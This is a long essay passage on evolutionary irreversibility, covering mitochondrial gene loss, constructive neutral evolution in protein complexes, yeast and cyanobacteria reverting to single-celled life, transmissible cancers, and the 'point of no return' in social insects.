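Human mitochondria have kept only 13 genes for proteins and import more than 1,000 other kinds of protein. To live on its own, a mitochondrion would need to regain the genes that moved to the nucleus, rewritten in its own slightly different genetic code. It would also need replacements for genes that the cell has lost altogether. The host has lost abilities too. Deacon thinks it descended from a microbe that could live without oxygen, and that it lost the machinery for doing so.

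Both of the routes described above could have contributed to gene loss in mitochondria. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* discusses the possibility that Black Queen losses among microbes living in mats made the ancestors of mitochondria and their future hosts dependent on each other before one moved inside the other. Once inside, the mitochondria lived in small, isolated populations where drift was stronger. The surviving genes don't show how much each route contributed, because a missing gene looks the same whether it was deleted to save resources or by chance.

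### Dependence that benefits nobody

In 1999, the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described constructive neutral evolution, a process that can create dependence even if no step toward it is useful. Suppose that protein A works alone and that protein B starts sticking to it by accident, with no effect on the cell. A mutation then makes A unstable on its own. Selection would ordinarily remove this mutation, but B holds A together, so the mutation does no harm and can spread by drift. The cell now needs B, even though it has gained no new ability.

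The process tends to run in one direction because a protein can usually become dependent on a partner in many ways. Suppose that a change at any of ten sites makes A depend on B, and that drift leaves each site in its harmless state half the time. All ten are then harmless at once only one time in 1,024. A single mutation might restore A's independence at first, but later none can, much as in a type 2 ratchet.

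Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, reconstructed a case of this kind. Complex cells acidify some of their internal compartments with a proton pump that includes a rotating ring of six proteins. In animals, the ring contains five copies of Vma3 and one of Vma16. In fungi, a third protein, Vma11, replaces one copy of Vma3, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of fungi, about 800 million years ago.

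Finnigan and colleagues compared 139 modern ring proteins, inferred the most probable sequences of their ancestors and made genes for them. They put these genes into baker's yeast that lacked one or more of its own ring proteins. This yeast cannot grow at high calcium levels, so growth indicated that the ancient protein worked. The protein from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11, and partly restored growth when both were missing. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it also restored growth in yeast that had none of the three modern proteins.

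The two proteins that existed after the duplication were less versatile, and each could replace only its own modern descendant. To find out why, the researchers fused ring proteins in fixed positions. The older protein worked on either side of Vma16, but each of its descendants worked on only one side. The two had lost different contacts, so a complete ring now needed both.

The two descendants differed from their common ancestor by 25 and 31 amino acids, but the experimenters reproduced most of the effect by introducing one historical change from each lineage into the ancestral protein. One change abolished the protein's ability to act as Vma3, and the other greatly reduced its ability to act as Vma11.

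Finnigan and colleagues found no evidence that the more complicated ring did anything new. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, Doolittle (2012) notes that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage, but he considers neutrality the best default assumption. An advantage of a tenth of a percent would be hard to see in this growth test, yet it could determine which version spreads in a large population of fungi. The experiment does show that the dependence required no new function, because mutations that only removed contacts were enough to produce it.

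### The hydrophobic ratchet

A more general version of this process affects proteins that join together. The parts of a protein's surface that touch water usually can't be oily, or hydrophobic, because oily patches make the protein unstable or cause it to clump. When two proteins pair up, the surfaces between them no longer touch water, so mutations that make those surfaces oily become harmless and accumulate. If the proteins later separated, the oily surfaces would be exposed to water, and the proteins would become unstable or clump.

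Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues found this pattern in steroid hormone receptors, which work in pairs. Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) describes how they recreated ancient receptors and tested the effects of mutations that occurred hundreds of millions of years ago. The ancient receptors worked no better in pairs than they would have alone, but the pairing has lasted 450 million years. The genetic code contributes to the ratchet because random mutations produce oily amino acids more often than an exposed surface can tolerate. The researchers also examined a large database of protein structures. Pillai and colleagues report that this ratchet probably entrenches a large majority of known complexes, whether or not they are useful.

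Other analyses limit that conclusion. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* supports the view that the ratchet shapes most paired proteins, but finds that selection also acts on the surfaces where they meet. Amino acids on those surfaces tend to change together, probably because the proteins have to fit properly. *Structural plasticity enables evolution and innovation of RuBisCO assemblies* finds that a six-part form of Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, could revert to a simpler two-part form.

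Researchers also disagree about how readily individual amino acids become entrenched. In earlier simulations, an amino acid that began as one of several acceptable options often became hard to replace as the rest of the protein changed. *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis* found that many of these simulated proteins were not evolving neutrally. When the researchers required fitness to stay constant, they saw little entrenchment. This suggests that neutral evolution does not always cause entrenchment, but it does not contradict the work on paired proteins, where a specific physical change hides a surface from water.

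The best evidence on how hard such dependence is to undo comes from another form of Rubisco, which consists of eight large proteins that do the chemical work and eight small ones. The small ones have been essential for more than two billion years, although older forms of the enzyme work without them. *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes* (Schulz, Zarzycki and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with reconstructed versions of the large protein from before and after the small one joined it.

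In the earlier version, a single historical mutation was enough to make the large protein clump into useless fibers whenever the small one was absent, and one mutation might have been enough to reverse that problem alone. But the later version stayed soluble alone only after the researchers restored 14 sites to their ancestral state, and even then it had no activity without the small protein. Restoring two more sites recovered about a quarter of the activity. The large protein had come to depend on its partner in several ways, so fixing one left the others. Some of the responsible mutations may have improved the enzyme when its partner was present, so the dependence may not have evolved neutrally throughout.

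### From protein complexes to collectives of organisms

Proteins are much easier to test than organisms because researchers can recreate an ancestral protein and introduce historical mutations one at a time. These experiments show that dependence can grow without improving the whole. A collective's permanence is therefore poor evidence that its members benefit from it.

Living in a group often substantially reduces a cell's fitness, whereas a protein pair that does no harm can last for the hundreds of thousands of generations that neutral decay by drift may need. Once selection for fast settling stops, single-celled revertants could overrun snowflake yeast in a few hundred generations, so neutral decay is far too slow to save such a group. Neutral decay can entrench groups that have already lasted a long time because they are useful, barely reduce fitness, or are held together by outside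 conditions.

Deacon argues that losing autonomy can also bring partners closer together. Once primates could no longer make vitamin C, traits that helped them get fruit became more valuable, including color vision, the ability to climb to outer branches and a taste for sugar. Similarly, once two microbes had each lost an ability that the other supplied, selection would then favor a tighter union, with the two staying close and eventually one living inside the other.

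This would help explain how independent organisms lost their autonomy, since each loss would have been harmless when it happened. But the primate example is weak support. Fruit also provides energy, so primates might have evolved color vision and a taste for sugar even if they had kept the gene. Deacon calls the microbial scenario "somewhat fanciful". A better test would be to evolve two microbes together until each had lost an ability, then see whether they evolved stronger attachment than pairs that still had both abilities.

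Cells in a body can also lose their independence without losing any genes. *The Evolution of Interdependent Cell Cycles During the Transition to Multicellularity* (Papoli Yazdi, Siddiq and colleagues, 2026 preprint) examines how cells came to need one another to survive and divide. Single-celled and multicellular species share much of the machinery that controls cell division. In the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, a set of genes called the retinoblastoma pathway links a cell's size to the number of times it divides. In multicellular organisms, the same pathway also responds to signals from other cells, so a cell may have everything it needs to divide and still not divide alone. Many animal and plant cells kill themselves when signals from their neighbors stop.

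Some single-celled organisms already have a weaker form of this dependence. The ciliate *Tetrahymena thermophila* releases a chemical signal that it needs for its own survival. In a sparse culture the signal drifts away and the cells quickly die. Papoli Yazdi and colleagues suggest that multicellular organisms may have built on signals like this one. Their paper provides a framework for comparing species and does not test how often each kind of change occurred. But it identifies a route to dependence that is absent from the protein experiments, in which evolution adds a requirement and leaves the original ability intact.

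### Deleted and silenced abilities

How hard a lost ability is to recover depends on what happened to the genes behind it.

| State of the genes | Example | What recovery would take |
|---|---|---|
| Intact but switched off | An essential enzyme in infected amoebae | A change in how the cell controls the gene |
| Damaged | Vitamin C synthesis in humans | One repair or many, depending on the damage |
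| Moved to a partner | Many mitochondrial genes | A working copy moved back |
| Deleted | Catalase in *Prochlorococcus* | A gene from another organism, or a new way to do the job |

In the alga *Volvox carteri*, a gene called *regA* keeps swimming cells from growing and reproducing, most likely by preventing them from making chloroplasts. In mutants without a working *regA*, these cells enlarge and become reproductive, so they had the ability all along. Other organisms can recover abilities their cells were not using without a mutation. When an experimenter cuts the freshwater animal *Hydra* in two, each half regrows into a complete animal, although no single cell can do this alone. Papoli Yazdi and colleagues conclude that regeneration is a property of the network of cells, so tests on single cells would miss it.

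Damaged genes are harder to recover, and the difficulty rises steeply with the number of repairs needed. In bacteria, a mutation that reverses one specific error arises roughly once in ten billion divisions, so a population of ten billion cells would produce it about once per generation. If two errors needed repair, it would take about ten billion generations for both repairs to occur in the same division, though less if cells with only one repair survived long enough to acquire the other.

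A lineage can sometimes regain a lost ability without reversing the original error. Pillai and colleagues describe an experiment on TetR, a protein that controls resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline in *E. coli* and changes its activity when another molecule binds to it. Researchers took five mutants that had lost this response and tested 960 further single mutations, of which 216, or 23%, restored it. Most of these were at different sites from the original damage. The mutants were otherwise stable, so the result applies best to abilities that a lineage has lost recently and only in part. No single mutation could repair the human vitamin C gene, for example, because whole sections of it are missing.

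A function can also return through a gene from another source. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, has no mitochondria. Most complex cells rely on their mitochondria to help make iron–sulfur clusters, which many essential proteins contain. *Monocercomonoides* makes them with genes that its ancestors acquired from bacteria, which ended its dependence on mitochondria without restoring the host's own ancestral machinery. In the proton-pump experiment, researchers similarly gave yeast that had lost both Vma3 and Vma11 one gene based on an ancestor that lived at least 800 million years ago, and the yeast recovered part of its growth.

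Silenced abilities are easier to recover only while their genes remain intact, and genes that no member of the group still uses eventually decay. At the mutation rate assumed earlier, half of these genes would be broken after about 690,000 generations, which is less than 2,000 years for a microbe that divides once a day.

A solo test alone cannot distinguish these cases, since a cell with a silenced gene and a cell with a deleted one may fail in the same way. An experimenter could also sequence the genes behind the missing ability, supply the signals that normally come from neighbors, or disable a suspected switch such as *regA*. If the cell recovers, the lineage still has the ability, and a return to solitary life may be much closer than the failed test suggested.

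## When cell groups return to single-celled life

If harmful side effects, division of labor and gene decay hold cells in groups, young and simple groups should return to single-celled life more readily than old, highly integrated ones. Snowflake yeast is young enough to show what happens before many of these changes have accumulated. In *The Cost of Being Big*, Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018) took five snowflake strains, each from a different population that had been selected for fast settling for 60 days, and stopped that selection. They grew three lines of each strain on agar plates and three in shaken liquid, for a total of 15 lines in each environment. Every day for 30 days, they diluted each line 200-fold and gave it fresh food, which allowed about 230 generations.

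### Yeast on plates and in liquid

On the plates, single cells were the majority in most lines after four days and dominated most lines after 17. By the end, every line was mostly single cells, with some very small clusters. At the start, 10% to 30% of each population had been fragments of one to three cells, but these were young clusters that went on to grow. Single cells isolated after 17 days stayed single, so the change was inherited. Some of the single cells on day four may also have been young clusters, because the fitness difference that Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano measured would raise the ratio of revertants to clusters only about 70-fold in four days.

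In liquid, the lines changed very little during the first two weeks and were still mostly multicellular after 30 days. William Ratcliff told the researchers that clusters remained dominant after 160 days in similar experiments.

In liquid, clusters had their usual disadvantage of about 10% against single cells, but on plates the disadvantage was about 20%. The larger figure is surprising because clusters and single cells grew equally fast on plates when the researchers tested them separately. Single cells drift apart in liquid, but on a plate their daughters stay close and crowd them, as the members of a cluster crowd each other.

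Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano attribute the clusters' extra fitness disadvantage to how cells land on the plate. An average cluster of the strain they modeled contains 146 cells, which all land in one place and compete for the food there, whereas 146 single cells land in many places. A simulation that gave both types the same growth rate but scattered them differently produced a disadvantage close to the measured one. The disadvantage shrank when cells could spread quickly into neighboring patches. A cell's fitness after leaving its group can therefore depend on how far it disperses, even if leaving doesn't make it grow faster.

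In liquid, the change was probably slow because the clusters became smaller. At a growth rate 10% lower than that of single cells, they should otherwise have lost their majority about 22 days after one revertant appeared among 100,000 cells. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano illustrate the effect of size with a spherical cluster in which only an outer layer grows. If that layer is 7.5 micrometers deep, 58% of a cluster with a radius of 30 micrometers is growing, compared with 88% at a radius of 15 micrometers and 100% at 7.5. By making smaller groups, a lineage can thus avoid most of the loss of growth that comes with living in groups, and single cells then have little advantage left. Very small clusters also survived on the plates, where the researchers calculate that single cells would need about 240 generations to eliminate them, even if single cells started as half the population.

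The experiment limits how strong a ratchet could have been in these strains. Sixty days of settling selection had produced larger clusters and more cell death, but any harm this did to solitary cells was too small to outweigh a 20% advantage. Competing the revertants against the original single-celled ancestor would show whether evolving in groups had still made them somewhat less fit as single cells.

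A companion paper, *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolutionary reversals to unicellularity* (2018), reports that every line reverted under strong selection against multicellularity. Adding selection in favor of multicellularity barely slowed the process. Sixty days in groups had left differences between the strains, and both chance and a line's ancestry affected how fast and in what way it reverted.

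### Breaking a gene to leave a group

Some yeast strains form clumps naturally. In *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, Kuzdzal‐Fick, Chen and Balázsi (2019) reversed the usual settling experiment with one of these strains. They let each culture stand for 45 minutes, long enough for large clumps to begin sinking, then started the next culture from the top of the tube. After 28 daily rounds, all three lines had become mainly single-celled.

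The researchers sequenced a sample from each line and found mutations in the gene *AMN1* in every sample. One sample contained two types of cell with different *AMN1* mutations, so the gene had mutated independently at least four times. Two of the mutations would almost certainly disable the gene, because one removes the signal that starts the protein and the other cuts the protein off after 19 amino acids.

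These clumps could therefore return to single cells through a mutation that disabled a gene, whereas snowflake yeast needs one that repairs *ACE2* or compensates for its loss. Even so, the snowflakes became single-celled on plates within weeks. At this early stage, the number of available mutations seems to have mattered less than how strongly the environment favored single cells, although the two experiments used different selection, so their speeds can't be compared directly.

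The clumping ancestors grew better than the new single cells after freezing and thawing, and after exposure to ethanol or hydrogen peroxide. Without these stresses, the single cells grew faster. A revertant that takes over an unstressed culture might therefore not survive a change in conditions that its ancestors could tolerate.

### What reverted yeast keeps from its time in groups

Snowflake yeast that has reverted to single cells looks like its distant single-celled ancestor but evolves differently. In *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2025), researchers took yeast that had gone from single cells to clusters and back, and selected it for fast settling again. Some strains rapidly became multicellular again. These strains could also produce multicellular offspring through selfing, a form of sexual reproduction in which a strain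 mates with itself.

Selfing creates no new genes, so these single cells must still have carried what they needed to form clusters, much as cells in a group can keep a dormant ability to live alone. The yeast has two copies of each gene, so a cell could have regained one working copy of a gene and kept one broken copy. That cell would separate normally, but some of its offspring would inherit two broken copies and stay attached.

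Joleen Khey (2022), in *Genotypic and Phenotypic Evolution in Experimental Microbial Populations*, found that reverted strains generally became multicellular faster than the original ancestor had. Replicates from the same lineage took similar amounts of time, but lineages differed from each other. A single gene accounted for multicellularity the first time it evolved, while several contributed the second time. In the 2025 study, some clusters also differed in cellular structure between populations. These yeast results support Dollo's original claim that a lineage keeps some trace of the stages it has passed through, even over only a few hundred generations, but they contradict the stronger claim that lost forms cannot return.

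One of Khey's reverted strains had evolved the ability to change its form in response to conditions. This ability had its own drawback, and further selection hardly improved it.

### A marine yeast that switches forms

The black marine yeast *Hortaea werneckii* routinely switches between multicellular and single-celled forms. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Kurita, Gohta Goshima and colleagues identified ten genes that control the switch. According to the news site The Microbiologist, the yeast's cells stay attached after dividing and form multicellular bodies when food is plentiful. When food is scarce, they bud and separate, which lets them drift to richer places. The protein Myb1 controls the switch. Cells separate when they contain a lot of it and stay together when they break it down.

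Deleting one gene could leave the yeast permanently single-celled or permanently multicellular, depending on the gene. Deleting a second gene could then restore the ability to switch. A lineage could therefore lose its single-celled form through one mutation, an extreme version of a type 2 ratchet, and regain it through another mutation elsewhere in the genome. The second mutation makes up for the first without reversing it, as in the bacterial protein TetR.

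Both forms seem to be useful in the sea. The team found strains that tend to form bodies on sponges and corals, where food is plentiful. When they mixed the two forms and ran water over them, the multicellular bodies tended to hold on while single cells washed away. Selection should preserve the switch in lineages that often meet conditions favoring each form. Some related species have lost it and are now always single-celled or always multicellular. Another relative, *Neodothiora pruni*, still switches but does not need Myb1, so the master control of a life cycle can be replaceable.

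### Inferring reversion from a family tree

Laboratory experiments last for months at most, so biologists have to rely on family trees of living species to study older cases. The simplest way to infer what the ancestors were like is parsimony, which means choosing the history with the fewest changes.

Suppose species A, B and C are multicellular and D is single-celled. C and D are each other's closest relatives, B is the next closest and A is more distant. All species outside this group are single-celled. The common ancestor of all four may have become multicellular and D's lineage later reverted, or A, B and C may have become multicellular separately. Which history looks better depends on which species the biologist has included.

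| Species in the tree | Changes if D reverted | Changes if D's ancestors were always single-celled | History that parsimony prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 3 | D reverted |
| B, C and D | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| C and D | 2 | 1 | D never reverted |

Extinct or unsampled relatives can therefore hide a real reversion. Parsimony can also lead us to infer a reversion that never happened, because it counts every change equally. Suppose becoming multicellular has a probability of 0.2 on any branch and reverting has a probability of 0.01. Ignoring the branches where nothing changes, one gain and one loss have a probability of 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002, while three gains have a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. The history without a reversion is four times as likely, even though it contains more changes. This is a serious concern for multicellularity because it evolves easily in the laboratory.

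Likelihood methods address this by estimating how often each kind of change occurs. Their estimates can still be wrong if one form also affects how often lineages split or die out, which can make a change look more or less common than it was. Counting reversions on a tree gives a minimum for successful ones but almost no information about how often reversions began, because revertants that soon died out do not appear on the tree.

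### Cyanobacteria

The strongest evidence for repeated reversion in nature comes from cyanobacteria, many of which grow as chains of cells called filaments. Schirrmeister, Antonelli and Bagheri inferred in *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria* (2011) that most living species, including most of the single-celled ones, descend from multicellular ancestors. They counted at least five returns to single-celled life. In the genus *Spirulina*, multicellularity then evolved again.

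From a tree of 1,254 cyanobacteria based on one gene, they chose 58 to represent the main branches. They reconstructed the ancestors on 10,000 versions of the smaller tree, since nobody knows exactly how the species are related. The versions required an average of nine changes of form, compared with 20 when the species were shuffled at random. Close relatives therefore tend to share a form, so it is reasonable to infer the forms of their ancestors.

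Schirrmeister and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on how easily each change occurs. In one test they made changes in one direction 12 times as frequent as in the other, then reversed the ratio. Three key early ancestors still came out as multicellular, with probabilities of at least 0.88. The lowest probability from any of their likelihood models was 0.79. My worked example above relied on unequal rates, but unequal rates don't seem to overturn this reconstruction.

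The exact number of returns is less certain. Three have well-supported positions on the tree, but the rest fall in a part where the branching order is unclear, and the number could be higher. Schirrmeister and colleagues also included equal numbers of single-celled and multicellular species, although most known cyanobacteria are multicellular, and this can distort the estimated rates of change. An earlier analysis by Blank and Sánchez-Baracaldo dated the origin of multicellular cyanobacteria to no earlier than about 2.5 billion years ago, but it lacked some of the early-branching multicellular species that could have changed the date.

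One of the well-supported returns led to a group of tiny marine cells that includes *Prochlorococcus*. After its ancestors stopped forming filaments, *Prochlorococcus* came to depend on other microbes to remove hydrogen peroxide, so returning to single-celled life does not guarantee self-sufficiency.

### Yeasts from multicellular fungi

Kӧvér, Cohen and colleagues note in *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast* that multicellular fungi have repeatedly given rise to mainly single-celled yeasts. Baker's yeast is one of these, so the snowflake experiments began with an organism whose distant ancestors had already lost multicellularity.

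Some yeasts can still behave a little like their ancestors. Kӧvér and colleagues tested whether 57 natural strains of fission yeast clump together and stick to surfaces. Both behaviors varied widely with the strain and with the food and drugs present. Deleting a single regulatory gene can make cells of this species stick. But a clump of yeast is much simpler than the branching network of threads that a mold grows, so the ease with which yeasts regain clumping is weak evidence that they could regain such a network.

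### Cancer

Biologists know of no cancer that has become a free-living microbe. A tumor cell still gets sugar, amino acids and oxygen from the blood, and the body keeps the cell's surroundings at a steady temperature and salt concentration. HeLa cells, which came from a patient's tumor in 1951, still divide in laboratories around the world, but only because people provide the same nutrients and conditions.

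The single-celled ancestors of animals probably ate bacteria, as their closest living single-celled relatives, the choanoflagellates, still do. To live on its own, a cancer cell would have to recover a similar way of feeding and survive in open water. Selection inside a tumor does not favor these abilities, because the cells that leave the most descendants there are those that grow best on what the body provides. An ordinary cancer also dies with its host, so whatever its cells have evolved is not passed on to the next cancer.

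Transmissible cancers outlive the body in which they began because the living cancer cells themselves move to new animals. One has passed between dogs, mainly during mating, for thousands of years. Two others spread among Tasmanian devils through bites, and several infect clams, mussels and other shellfish, apparently by traveling through seawater.

Whether these lineages count as revertants depends on what the group is. Their cells no longer need the body they came from, and needing a host for food does not make them part of it, by the standard that West and colleagues apply to lions and zebras. The lineages resemble single-celled parasites, but they have not regained the ability to live without an animal. They need hosts that meet or live near one another, and the dog cancer has repeatedly taken mitochondria from its hosts, probably replacing its own damaged ones. Thousands of years of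 evolution outside the original body have made that cancer a better parasite, but there is no sign that it is becoming free-living.

### Complexity, age and ecology

Ecology has the clearest effect on the speed of reversion. The same yeast strains, with the same history, became single-celled on plates but stayed mostly multicellular in liquid. Ecology may also explain why some simple groups last. In a talk at KITP, a research institute in California, Michael Travisano cited a reconstruction of the volvocine algae in which some traits occasionally reverted, while one simple body plan, a hollow-looking ball of similar cells with no division of labor, remained stable in several lineages for 200 million years. Its persistence is more consistent with each volvocine form suiting a particular environment than with a ratchet driven by specialization.

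No known animal lineage has evolved into free-living single cells. This is hard to explain by ecology, because animals have lived in almost every habitat where single-celled organisms thrive. The myxozoans, parasitic relatives of jellyfish, have shrunk to microscopic size, but their spores still contain several cells.

The effect of a lineage's age on reversion is hard to assess because the evolutionary trees do not show how long each reverted lineage had lived in groups. Age probably matters only through the changes that build up over time. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano expect reversion to become less common as groups grow more integrated and Libby and colleagues' ratcheting mutations accumulate, but their strains were too young to test this. The volvocine algae suggest that a lineage can also live in groups for a very long time without becoming much more complex.

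Complexity fits the known cases better. *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast* distinguishes simple multicellular organisms, many of which can switch forms, from those with complex tissues and a fixed program of development. The complex kind occurs only in animals, plants, fungi, and brown and red algae. The three well-supported returns in cyanobacteria all happened in a branch whose sampled species have no specialized cells. Yeasts are fungi, one of the complex groups, but their ancestors may have been simple threads rather than mushrooms.

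The number of cell types is probably a proxy for how many of its basic needs a cell meets through the group. A yeast cell or a cell in a simple filament takes in its own food and can divide to found a new population. Most animal cells can do neither outside a body. Land plants are harder to explain. A leaf cell makes its own sugar, and single cells of some plants can grow into whole plants in the laboratory, yet no land plant is known to have become single-celled. A leaf cell relies on the rest of the plant for water and minerals, so photosynthesis alone may not be enough for it to live on its own.

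The comparison rests on few independent cases. Animals include more than a million species, but all inherited multicellularity and a dependence on other cells for food from one ancestor. Their failure to revert is strong evidence that reversion is very rare in animals, but much weaker evidence about why. A better comparison would use lineages of similar age and habitat whose cells differ in what they can do alone.

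## Social insects and the point of no return

Insects allow a better comparison because colony life evolved in them many times, and some lineages have returned to nesting alone while others never have. Biologists call a species eusocial if adults of different generations live together and cooperate in raising young, with some members breeding while others mostly help. Only about 2% of known insect species are eusocial, but they make up most of the world's insect biomass.

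The biologist Edward O. Wilson, who gives these figures in *One Giant Leap* (2008), suggested in the early 1970s that social evolution has a "point of no return". A lineage passes it when so many adaptations of behavior, anatomy and development have become linked that it can no longer return to solitary life. Wilson places this point at the origin of a worker caste with its own anatomy.

In a paper with Bert Hölldobler, Wilson described going back as "impossible, or at least difficult and uncommon". That wording allows for exceptions, so a single reversal would not refute the hypothesis. Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007), in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*, complain that the hypothesis had become almost the default explanation although nobody had stated a mechanism for it.

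### Castes and totipotency

In *The evolution of eusociality*, Kreider and Pen define a caste as a form, such as queen, worker or soldier, that an insect cannot change once it has developed. Some biologists also use the word for roles that adults can switch between. A totipotent insect can still do every task, including reproduction. Kreider and Pen count an insect as able to reproduce in this sense only if it can produce both sons and daughters without help, and those offspring can do the same.

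That requirement matters because of how ants, bees and wasps determine sex. Fertilized eggs become females and unfertilized eggs become males. A worker that has ovaries but never mates can therefore usually have sons but not daughters, so she can pass on her genes but cannot found a line of solitary females.

Kreider and Pen object that nobody has explained why a caste that is fixed for an insect's lifetime should also mark a point of no return for its descendants. In honey bees, for example, a larva's food determines whether she becomes a queen or a worker. An adult worker cannot turn into a queen, but she still carries the genes for being one. The lineage therefore keeps the genes for abilities its workers have lost, much as the germ cells of *Volvox* keep the genes for swimming.

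### Sweat bees and ants

Most social sweat bees live in colonies of one breeding female and two to twelve workers. In 2002, the entomologist Bryan Danforth inferred that eusociality had evolved three times in these bees and disappeared as many as twelve times. Jones, Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality*, count two origins and a dozen losses. These counts depend on the family tree and on how easily each change occurs, but losses are not rare in any plausible count.

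Sweat bee workers can still mate and reproduce when there is no queen, and some species build both social and solitary nests. If daughters leave the nest instead of staying to help, a lineage can become solitary without recovering any lost ability.

Some returns to solitary life followed changes that kept mothers and grown daughters apart. Wilson describes two sweat bee species that switched from collecting pollen from many plants to collecting it from only a few. This shortened their season, leaving no time for a second generation to grow up and help. Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees*, found a similar pattern in large carpenter bees, whose solitary species live in cooler climates and raise one brood a year instead of several. Small carpenter bees became solitary in some lineages that do not reuse their nests.

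According to *Phylogeny and evolution of eusocial insects* (Brady, Danforth and Cardinal), eusociality evolved once in ants and no lineage has lost it. Workers in most ant species cannot mate, and some have no ovaries at all. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (Field, 2025) explains why large colonies favor such workers. If a queen dies and one of her four workers replaces her, each worker has on average a one in four chance of breeding. Among 10,000 workers the chance is one in 10,000, so ovaries and sperm-storage organs hardly justify the resources they use. Workers without them are more efficient, which lets the colony grow, and in a larger colony the organs are even less useful.

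In the other old lineages, too, workers have lost abilities they would need to live alone. Workers of honey bees, stingless bees, bumblebees and vespine wasps (the group that includes yellowjackets) never mate, though many can lay eggs that become males. Workers of the higher termites are completely sterile. Honey bee and stingless bee queens have lost the ability to start a nest without a swarm of workers.

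### The allodapine bees

The contrast between sweat bees and ants suggests that losing totipotency is what prevents a return to solitary life. Chenoweth and colleagues tested this with the allodapines, bees that nest in hollow stems and similar tunnels. Their colonies rarely exceed ten females, and in nearly every species all females can nest and reproduce alone. If losing the ability to live alone is what keeps insects social, allodapines should have returned to solitary life as readily as sweat bees.

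Only one allodapine species, the African bee *Halterapis nigrinervis*, seemed to have lost social life. An earlier study had examined just eleven of its nests and concluded that any extra females were young adults about to leave. Chenoweth and colleagues collected 52 nests and found two or more females in 28 of them. Nests with several females were much more likely to contain young. Larger females also had more developed ovaries than their smaller nestmates, which indicates a reproductive hierarchy. The species was therefore social, which left no known case of an allodapine lineage losing social life. Chenoweth and colleagues estimated from DNA differences that allodapines had been social for at least 40 million years.

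The nest counts also suggest why the bees stay. Nests with one female held an average of 0.75 young and nests with two held 2.13, so the second female was associated with 1.38 more young, nearly twice the average for a lone female. If she is as closely related to those young as she would be to her own, she does better by staying. The counts come from a single season, and some of the lone females may have been young or in poor nests, so the real benefit could be smaller.

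Chenoweth and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to protection from predators. Most bees, including nearly all sweat bees, seal each egg in a cell with all the food the larva will need. The cell gives the young some protection while their mother is away, and they can finish growing if she dies. Allodapines instead raise their young together in an open tunnel and feed them as they grow. A lone mother must leave them unguarded whenever she forages, and they starve if she dies. A second adult greatly reduces both risks. Habitat cannot explain the difference, because allodapines live everywhere from deserts to rainforests.

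On this view, the bees are physically able to nest alone but remain social because solitary nesting is dangerous for their young. The evidence that they can nest alone is strong, but the evidence that predation keeps them social is more circumstantial. It relies on earlier field studies and on the fact that ants, termites and social wasps also raise their young in unsealed chambers or cells. A more direct test would be to move one group of allodapines to nests that predators cannot enter and follow it for many generations.

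Allodapine bees have stayed social for tens of millions of years without specialized castes, so castes are not necessary for sociality to last that long. Castes might still be enough to keep ants social, even though something else keeps allodapines social.

### Workers that never mate

In 1911, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared an ant colony to an animal's body, with queens as the reproductive cells and workers as the rest of the body. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, revive this idea. They argue that a lineage passes the point of no return when every member belongs for life to one physically distinct caste and the workers never mate. By their account, this has happened in ants, corbiculate bees (the group that includes honey bees, stingless bees and bumblebees), vespine wasps and higher termites. It has not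 happened in *Polistes* paper wasps, where another female can take over the breeding if the dominant one disappears.

Boomsma and Gawne think permanent castes can evolve only where parents mate for life. A female whose mother mated with only one male is related to her siblings by one half on average, the same as to her own offspring. Selection then favors helping her mother whenever this adds more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up. They argue that this advantage has to persist for an enormous number of generations before evolution can rebuild development around permanent castes.

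*A unified model of Hymenopteran preadaptations that trigger the evolutionary transition* suggests how workers might have stopped mating. In the model, species in seasonal environments evolve to produce an all-female first brood and to mate only once a year, after the second brood matures. Females in the first brood have no males to mate with, so they help their mother, and later mutations can adapt them to that role. If real lineages followed this path, workers didn't mate because no males were available, long before they lost the ability to mate, which would be a good example of contingent irreversibility.

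In many lineages with permanent castes, queens later began to mate with several males. If a queen bee mates with ten males who father equal numbers of daughters, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings falls from 0.5 to 0.275, assuming equal numbers of brothers and sisters. The worker would then have to raise about 1.8 siblings to make up for each offspring she gives up. On Boomsma and Gawne's account, workers go on helping because by then they have no alternative. Kreider and Pen reply that this is a verbal addition to the mathematical theory. They argue that the theory's models do not include how castes develop, so they cannot show why a lineage would be unable to regain totipotency. Another possible explanation is that large colonies make each worker so productive that she still does better by helping.

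What would count against Boomsma and Gawne is also hard to say, because they define a major transition as irreversible and class later losses of a caste as reductions that never restore the ancestral state. Some parasitic ants, for example, no longer produce workers and rely on those of another species. These ants still need a colony, so it is reasonable not to count them as solitary. A stronger counterexample would be a free-living species whose ancestors had permanent castes but whose females all mate and raise their young alone.

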